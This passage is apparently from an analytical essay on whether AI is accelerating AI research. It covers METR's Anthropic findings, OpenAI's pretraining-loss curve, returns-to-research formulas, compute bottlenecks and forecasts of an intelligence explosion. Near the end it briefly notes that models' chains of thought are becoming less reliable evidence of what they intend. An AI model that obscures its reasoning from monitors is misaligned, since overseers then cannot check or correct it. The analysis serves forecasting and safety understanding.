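This is a reasonable commercial motive, but it means outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, according to Mowshowitz, so the finding probably doesn't just reflect the team's expectations.

#### A jump or a faster pace

Much of the apparent speedup could come from one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above Anthropic's earlier models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that this score might overstate the lasting pace, because Anthropic may have given the model more computation than the trend would predict or tuned it more closely to the company's own benchmarks. Results from the public models alone could plausibly be explained by a one-time jump followed by a return to the old pace.

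The unreleased models made that reading less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview. A jump and a faster pace can also occur together. The commenter dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it, which was still 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 when the slope changed ten weeks later, to allow time for the model to affect research. These fits use few models with large margins of error, but they suggest that a jump does not explain the whole change.

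#### The causes

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Companies were already adding compute quickly before October 2025, and continued growth at the same rate can help sustain progress without causing a break in the trend. METR had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each part of training, so it could check directly whether growth had accelerated.

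The share due to AI is much harder to estimate. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. Other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

The interviews gave some reasons to credit AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. But METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs of this. So AI probably helped mostly by making it easier for people to test their ideas, rather than by coming up with its own.

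Hiring is another possible explanation for any speedup. According to dprkay, one of the eleven researchers METR quotes named it as the biggest factor, and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third favored a factor other than AI, but Anthropic redacted which one.

If METR's two central guesses are right, AI's effect is smaller than the headline figure. When the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without the extra AI help would have risen by 20 percent. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Other combinations give other results:

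| Pace compared with before October 2025 | If AI caused 50% of the increase | If AI caused 80% of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 times | 1.5 | 2.1 |

These figures slightly understate how much AI has sped up research, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI between March 2024 and October 2025, and the calculation includes only the help added since then.

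These figures are far below the speedup that staff perceived. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, the pace at which models improve would rise much less than twelvefold, because the parts of the work that AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law).

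### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic had reached a similar estimate before METR published its own. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had become less confident of this because models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement.

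The private version, which METR could read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure with such data, so the public wording suggested more precision than Anthropic had.

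In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical of Anthropic's previous report, from February. It agreed then that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. One problem was a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

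### Whether Anthropic just caught up with OpenAI

nostalgebraist has a simpler explanation for the speed-up that METR found. The ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help had caused a new general speed-up on top of the first, the best models should now be improving at four times the original pace. Instead, each company's pace has doubled once. Anthropic may therefore have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year or so after OpenAI did.

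The dates don't fit this explanation well. Anthropic released a model that could reason at length in February 2025, about eight months before its pace changed. The explanation requires that the company took most of a year to get the full benefit of training reasoning models on a large scale. That is possible, and the factor Anthropic redacted may be something like this, but nobody outside the company can tell.

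The dates also make it hard to explain the start of the speed-up by AI's help. A model released in late 2025 depends on research from the preceding months, and METR's first trial found that experienced developers were slower with the AI tools of early 2025. Coding agents improved a lot during the year, but they had little time to affect the first models on the new trend. This supports METR's view that other factors were important at first.

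It also raises a problem with the 80 percent estimate. If Anthropic's pace doubled in October 2025 and has stayed the same since, AI could have become the main cause only if the original causes weakened as AI's help grew. That may have happened, for example if gains from reinforcement learning slowed just as agents became useful. Or the pace may have risen in stages, as dprkay suspects, to about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and 2 times only recently. METR's data are too sparse to settle the point.

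### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss can measure progress without benchmarks. At each point in a text it was not trained on, a model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p*. A model with a loss of 0.99 typically gives the right token a probability of 37 percent, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it 47 percent. Companies rarely publish these figures because they reveal how good their pretraining is.

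On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that tracking how well models predict text is key to understanding progress in AI. OpenAI had measured the loss on a fixed set of text from its own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

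METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected lines to the loss figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

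The ratio is so large partly because the loss had hardly fallen before. If it had been falling by 0.05 a year, the recent pace would count as a threefold speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. During those years, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training after pretraining and from the move to reasoning models.

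#### Delayed research and unused chips

The long flat period suggests an explanation that doesn't involve AI's help. The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. A model known internally as Spud followed around March 2026, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described it as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power it previously couldn't use for pretraining.

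Such a delay can produce a sharp break even if research proceeds at a constant pace. Suppose researchers find one improvement a month, and each lowers the loss by 0.005. If the company can't use any of them in a large model for two years, the published loss stays flat for 24 months and then drops by 0.12 when the company uses them all. The chart therefore doesn't show when researchers found the improvements.

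One detail in OpenAI's figures supports the part about computing power. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. So the first part of the recent fall in loss only brought it back to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model. GPT-5.5 may have needed less computing power to get there, which would be progress in training methods, but the loss alone doesn't show how much it used. Later models had a much lower loss.

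The interviews with OpenAI's researchers are also consistent with a late role for AI, since the researchers credited Codex with helping to generate insights about pretraining only for November's GPT-6.2 Astra. The fall began in about February, so AI's ideas probably did not start it. AI could still have helped earlier by writing code and running experiments, and its ideas may have contributed to the latest part of the fall.

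#### Errors in the measurement

Some of the change could also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse at predicting the text as a whole. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the new tokens could have hidden some of the progress made in 2024 and made the flat period look flatter. But OpenAI introduced them long before February 2026, so they can't explain the steep fall in loss since then.

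The philosopher Toby Ord has raised two other doubts. He suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI acknowledges the set of test text is small. Ord also points out that the test text is code. If developers now include more code in the training data, loss on code will fall faster than loss on other text, and the chart will exaggerate general progress.

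Ivanov tested the second objection on open models. He measured their loss on web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written too late for the models to have trained on it. The three results were strongly correlated, and his conclusions hardly changed whichever text he used. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't rule out an unusual shift towards code at OpenAI.

Anthropic's record is a better check, since the company trains different models and measures them on different text. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Before 2026, Anthropic's loss had kept falling, while OpenAI's had been almost flat. We would expect this pattern if only OpenAI had a backlog to work through. The smaller change at Anthropic is harder to explain by a backlog,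 so AI's help may explain more of it.

### Why the benchmark scores didn't speed up as well

Neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), a similar score that METR calculates, shows a break in early 2026. If OpenAI's pretraining began to improve seven times as fast at that time, one might expect the ECI to have started rising much faster too.

Three METR researchers offered an explanation on 5 December, in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its main reports. According to Techkoll, they think models differ both in pretraining and in how effectively they use extra output tokens. A model that makes good use of a long chain of thought can score higher even if its pretraining has hardly improved. Benchmarks in the ECI and the MCI let models write as much as they need, so the scores reflect both pretraining and the use of extra tokens.

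Slower gains from long reasoning can offset faster gains from pretraining. As an invented example, suppose that before 2026 better pretraining added 2 points a year to OpenAI's scores and better use of long reasoning added 14. If pretraining then adds 14 points a year and long reasoning adds 2, pretraining contributes seven times as much as before, but the total still rises by 16 points a year. METR's note says that the balance between the two has varied among OpenAI's models over time. That is consistent with such an offset, though the researchers present it only as a possible explanation.

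The same idea explains the opposite pattern in 2024, when GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different scores. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's log-perplexity, according to overfeed.news. Either a model's pretraining loss or its ability to correct itself could improve sharply without any change in the other. The sevenfold figure therefore describes one ingredient of progress and does not show that AI research has sped up sevenfold.

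When models begin to solve every task in a test, its makers write a harder one, and developers then train models to do better on it. dprkay suggests that this cycle may keep the ECI rising steadily even if underlying ability does not improve steadily. The ECI could then show only part of a real speed-up in 2026.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about scores and losses:

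| Cause | Benchmark scores | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger-scale training of reasoning models | Rise faster when each company adopts it, mostly on tasks with checkable answers | Hardly changes |
| Delayed pretraining research and unused chips | Rise to some extent | Falls quickly, then more slowly once the backlog is gone |
| AI's help with research | Rise faster at every company that relies on agents, and more so as agents improve | Falls faster for the same amount of computation |
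| Errors in measurement | The change disappears with other tests or scales | The change disappears with other text |

OpenAI's progress in 2024 closely matches the first row. Scores improved faster, the loss stayed almost flat, and agents were not yet good enough to do much research. The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 fits the second row best, because it followed a long standstill and began before researchers reported important ideas from AI. But if the loss is still falling as fast after another year, two years of saved-up research will no longer be enough to explain the fall.

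The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up progress comes from Anthropic. Its models' scores have risen faster since late 2025, their loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026, and METR, which saw the internal evidence, thinks AI now accounts for most of the speed-up. But the first part of the speed-up came rather early for AI's help to have caused it, and OpenAI's scores have not sped up a second time, although its researchers also use agents heavily.

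The lack of a break in OpenAI's trend is weaker evidence against AI speeding up research than it looks. AI can speed up research without changing the trend if progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose the gains from reinforcement learning were running out at OpenAI just as agents began to save its researchers time. The scores might then have stayed on trend, whereas without agents they would have fallen below it. For the same reason, an unbroken trend in time horizons doesn't show that AI contributes nothing.

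The fourth claim in the inference, that AI is now speeding up AI research, is therefore probably true of Anthropic by October 2026, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The published evidence is compatible with both a 1.2-fold and a 2-fold speedup. The public record of OpenAI's scores and losses is compatible with a similar effect but can also be explained without one.

A company could get more direct evidence by training models with its old and new methods on the same amount of computation. Doing this for the methods of several successive years would show how fast the methods improve, without the effects of more chips or a backlog of ideas. The company could then check whether that pace changed when its researchers got better agents. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which bear on this question, but Anthropic redacted them.

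## Whether faster research would keep getting faster

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, could set off runaway progress in AI. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Ord 2026, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*).

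That conclusion doesn't follow, because progress can slow down even when machines do all the designing. If the second machine is twice as good a designer but the next improvement takes four times as much work, that improvement will take twice as long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies, whose progress may not accelerate even after AI has taken over all of their research. Acceleration depends on whether each improvement raises AI's capacity for research by more than it raises the difficulty of the next improvement.

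### Returns to research

The modern argument is mostly about software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that determine what AI can do with a given set of chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can use better software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. The simplest calculation therefore holds the number of chips fixed. It also assumes that AI does all the research.

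Let *S* be the quality of the software, measured by how much research AI can do on those chips. Let *r*, the returns to research, be the number of times *S* doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The time each doubling takes then follows in four steps:

1. To double *S*, the total effort so far has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Because this is true of every doubling, each one needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before.
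3. After each doubling, AI does twice as much research per month.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1, the extra effort and the extra capacity cancel out and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. Above 1 it accelerates, and below 1 it slows down. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total |
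|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 months | 27 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good, so a modest difference in *r* separates a few years from a working lifetime.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast, but in practice they duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this with a second number, *p*. Doubling the number of researchers makes the work go 2^*p* times as fast, and each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. A lower *p* makes the acceleration more gradual but doesn't turn it into a slowdown. If *p* is 0.5 and *r* is 1.2, the second doubling takes 5.7 months instead of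 5.3.

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 55 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Software will run into physical limits first, so the formula must stop being accurate at some point.

Ord also objects that real AI systems improve in steps. If a company needs at least three months to build and train each model, it can complete the loop at most 40 times in ten years. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite, though growth could still be much faster than exponential. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no new training run, so the company could repeat part of the loop much more often.

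### What the estimates of *r* rest on

Researchers have to estimate *r* from past research, which people did. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of automation, uses a value of about 1.25 that Erdil and colleagues found in fields such as computer vision and computer chess. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concluded from the same work that returns might be high enough for explosive growth, but the evidence was inconclusive. Forethought's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate at first.

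Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) covers computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval rules out a slowdown, because it lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates to calculate how fast progress could become after full automation. These give *r* = 1.39 and *p* = 1.40, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress increases tenfold in about 17 months, after which a year's progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. But a *p* of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers work 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of the model allows for duplicated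 work and doesn't let *p* exceed 1. With *p* = 1 and the same *r*, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

The data behind these estimates are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each field, which leaves out useful work from neighbouring fields. Historical estimates also measure reductions in the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computation each one uses after training. The returns to these two kinds of progress may differ.

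Growth in computing power is a more serious problem because companies got more chips and more researchers at the same time, so an analyst may credit researchers with gains that needed the chips. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, gives large gains with a lot of training compute and relatively small ones with little. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available. If most progress were like this, *r* would fall as soon as the supply of chips stopped growing.

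Other omissions could make the true value higher. Most estimates leave out progress in reinforcement learning and in the tools that agents use. They also count a more capable AI as a larger number of ordinary researchers, although even a very large number of them may not be able to replace one exceptional researcher.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, found that some earlier analyses had used overly conservative figures for software progress, and that correcting them makes an explosion more likely. But those analyses also left out improvements that work mainly at large scale, and including these makes a shortage of compute a bigger obstacle.

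### When compute is the bottleneck

Fully automated research would have plenty of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. If an AI uses 500,000 tokens to do one researcher's daily work, those chips could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. But the researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and this estimate assumes that all the chips are used to run the researchers.

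How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can replace experiments. Economists describe this with a production function such as

research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *L* is labour, *C* is compute for experiments, and both equal 1 today. The exponent ρ determines how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so with compute fixed at 1 the output can never exceed (½)^(1/ρ).

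| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 (the limiting case) | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

At ρ = −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project in which AI speeds up half the work. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives the example of ρ = −0.2, which limits the speed-up to about 30-fold even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI.

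With a limit of 16, a year's progress could still happen in little more than three weeks, but the acceleration couldn't sustain itself. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that once output nears its limit, progress keeps accelerating only if new ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an intelligence explosion.

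### Evidence on whether labour can replace compute

Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute and researchers can replace each other from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have bought so much more compute per researcher that compute's share of their spending rose. That share did rise, and the estimate corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, a value at which compute does not limit research progress.

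They then changed one assumption, because researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the company's best models, and those models keep growing. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each calculation has become cheaper. Under the new assumption, labour and experiments could hardly replace each other, and even a huge AI workforce would achieve almost nothing extra without more compute.

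The second result is especially fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of full-size experiments each company could run never changes, yet the effect of that number is one of the things they wanted to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, which is hard to reconcile with the assumed ratio unless the two figures define research differently. Both results come from 27 observations of four companies, so neither is strong evidence.

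One reply to the compute objection is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already extrapolate from small models. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving doesn't change whether the loop can sustain itself. If models keep growing and the smallest useful test stays at a thousandth of their size, the tests grow too, so AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

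AI could also choose its experiments better and so waste less compute on ideas that fail. Cunningham and colleagues report some evidence for this. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. But those decisions came in projects that people had already started, and choosing the next step of a project is easier than choosing which project to start.

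Researchers' guesses suggest that compute matters less than the pessimistic estimate implies. According to Forethought, AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* thought that a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by only 40 percent. They had no experience of such a cut, and their answer may not hold for a thousandfold one. Cunningham and colleagues propose that a company could learn more by giving some teams extra AI labour and others extra compute, then comparing their results.

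Forethought's simulation assumes a middle case, ρ = 0, in which limited compute slows research but never stops it from speeding up. It starts with AI that gives a company 900 times as much research labour, which makes software progress between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The simulation gives about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress would then happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years' progress. Forethought warns that these results depend partly on guesses, especially about how much software can improve before it reaches its limits.

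### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The loop in which AI speeds up AI research could begin to sustain itself before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI would have to help. In past data, doubling training compute raised a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect and requires doubling research effort. For the loop to keep going, a 4.5-point gain must then make AI useful enough to double research effort, which works out to an increase of about 15 percent per point.

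The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable speed-up. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Research also needs compute, so total research effort rises less than researchers' productivity does.

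The threshold is as uncertain as the figure it is compared with. It depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and Cunningham and colleagues list very different estimates. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume, the threshold would be:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (their assumption) | 15% |
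| 10-fold | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate from Epoch AI's February analysis is right, the 9 percent is already above the threshold. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and recent models have probably added more per point than earlier ones. So the calculation gives some reason to think the loop did not yet sustain itself, but it doesn't show that the loop was far from doing so.

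A loop can also sustain itself for a while and then stall, once the parts of training that AI can't improve make up most of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI probably helps most where results are easy to check. They also describe a slower loop, in which better models bring in more revenue and the company uses it to buy more chips. That loop can ease the shortage of compute, but it depends on customers and construction. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, extends the argument to an economy in which abundant AI speeds up technology and production in general.

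### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. If software and compute contribute equally to progress and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and compute also contribute equally to software research, tripling its pace takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for some uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises the figure to about ten times, because faster research has already used up some of the easier ideas. If such gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

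The extrapolation has the advantage of starting from a company's measured progress, whereas most arguments about *r* start from research that people did years ago. Forecasters have also underestimated this progress. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

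Cotra's steps also magnify any error in the starting figure. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, which METR's team would not have found surprising, software is improving 1.6 times as fast and labour has risen only 2.6-fold. Cotra notes that her figure of ten fits the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report, but people have misjudged their own speed before. She didn't take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted parts.

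Her own argument also gives a reason the acceleration might level off. As ideas get harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace. A tenfold gain in labour could therefore do no more than keep the pace doubled. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on *r* and ρ, which METR's public figures don't show.

### The AI Futures Project and its critics

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on METR's time horizons. Its first milestone is an "Automated Coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, the group moved its forecasts earlier, partly because it cut its estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to about four. METR's November figure of 3.6 months is shorter still, which supports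 that revision.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the trend in time horizons holds, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take a person several months. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, *AI 2027* also assumes that very strong coding agents will mature into research agents that understand experiments better. Measuring time horizons on well-specified tasks can't confirm this.

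Much depends on that assumption. Forethought reports that *AI 2027* expected a superhuman coder to speed up progress about 5 times and a superhuman researcher to speed it up 417 times. If coding improves on schedule but research judgement doesn't, most of the predicted acceleration won't happen. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* traces much of the disagreement between the group and the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu to a quantity that nobody can yet measure and that has no historical parallel.

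### Judgement, slow feedback and adoption

Some of the best evidence for doubting an explosion comes from experiments by Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents did the engineering but couldn't turn weak ideas into good research. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed that repeated attempts can't make up for a verifier that accepts wrong answers. If an automated laboratory can't tell good results from bad ones, adding a million AI researchers may mostly produce more bad results.

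Slow feedback, such as the wait for a training run, limits how much even good judgement can help. Chan and colleagues add that AI can test changes to its own software quickly, but fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI may speed up progress in narrow skills, such as optimising code, well before it speeds up progress in broadly useful abilities.

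Adoption can also lag, because regulation or slow organisational change may lead companies to keep human researchers after AI could replace them. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such cancellations directly affect the feedback loop that runs through revenue and new chips.

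The main reply is that a software loop doesn't need the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a new model internally on the day it is ready, and it knows its own work better than any customer's. Slow adoption elsewhere would delay the effects on hospitals or factories but not necessarily on AI research. The objection about judgement is harder to dismiss, though the Anthropic comparison suggests that models' judgement is improving. An agent with mediocre judgement can help a great deal while people make the important choices, but it can't replace those people, as the formula for *r* assumes it can.

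Surveyed experts and forecasters have been cautious. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 percent chance that effective compute, which combines more chips with better software, would grow three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave it 8 percent. Both groups answered before the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

### How far OpenAI and Anthropic say they are

OpenAI says it has not yet reached full recursive self-improvement. Kahn reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. OpenAI says that, for now, people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. It also admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

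Safety concerns could slow the feedback loop. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", because models' chains of thought are becoming less reliable evidence of what the models intend. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until they have shared safety standards. But he also thinks the need for defensive systems is the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly, so his views aren't clear evidence that a slowdown is coming.

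Anthropic's statements suggest it is closer to a major speed-up than to full automation. In its filing to go public, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. That threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But a company can cross it while people still direct all the research, so crossing it wouldn't by itself be recursive self-improvement as Anthropic defines it. In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

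Pachocki and Clark both co-wrote Chan and colleagues' paper, which concludes that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching it. Both men have seen internal evidence that outsiders haven't. They also work for companies that benefit when investors expect rapid progress, although a public warning about losing control of that progress seems unlikely to attract them.

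### Where self-correction enters

Most of these arguments don't depend on models correcting their own answers. Good's argument requires only that machines design better machines. The formula for *r* relates research effort to results, regardless of how the researcher works. Cotra's estimate starts from benchmark scores, and the loop through revenue requires only customers who will pay for better models. AI that writes faster training code could contribute to a feedback loop even if it never noticed its own mistakes, as long as automated tests rejected its bad code.

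Full automation is different because no person is left to catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose a project has 100 steps, and at each step an agent has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake that will ruin the project unless it is fixed. If the agent fixes none of these mistakes, it completes the project about 37 percent of the time. If it fixes nine out of ten, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. The long tasks that the AI Futures Project's forecasts rely on therefore require agents that can recover from errors, though those agents can use test results and other outside feedback to do so.

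Unaided self-correction matters most for the compute objection. Researchers use experiments to find out whether an idea was wrong. A model that could work this out just by reasoning for longer would need fewer experiments, which means a higher ρ in the production function. So far, models correct themselves much more reliably with outside feedback than without it. In AI research, that feedback usually comes from experiments, which need chips.
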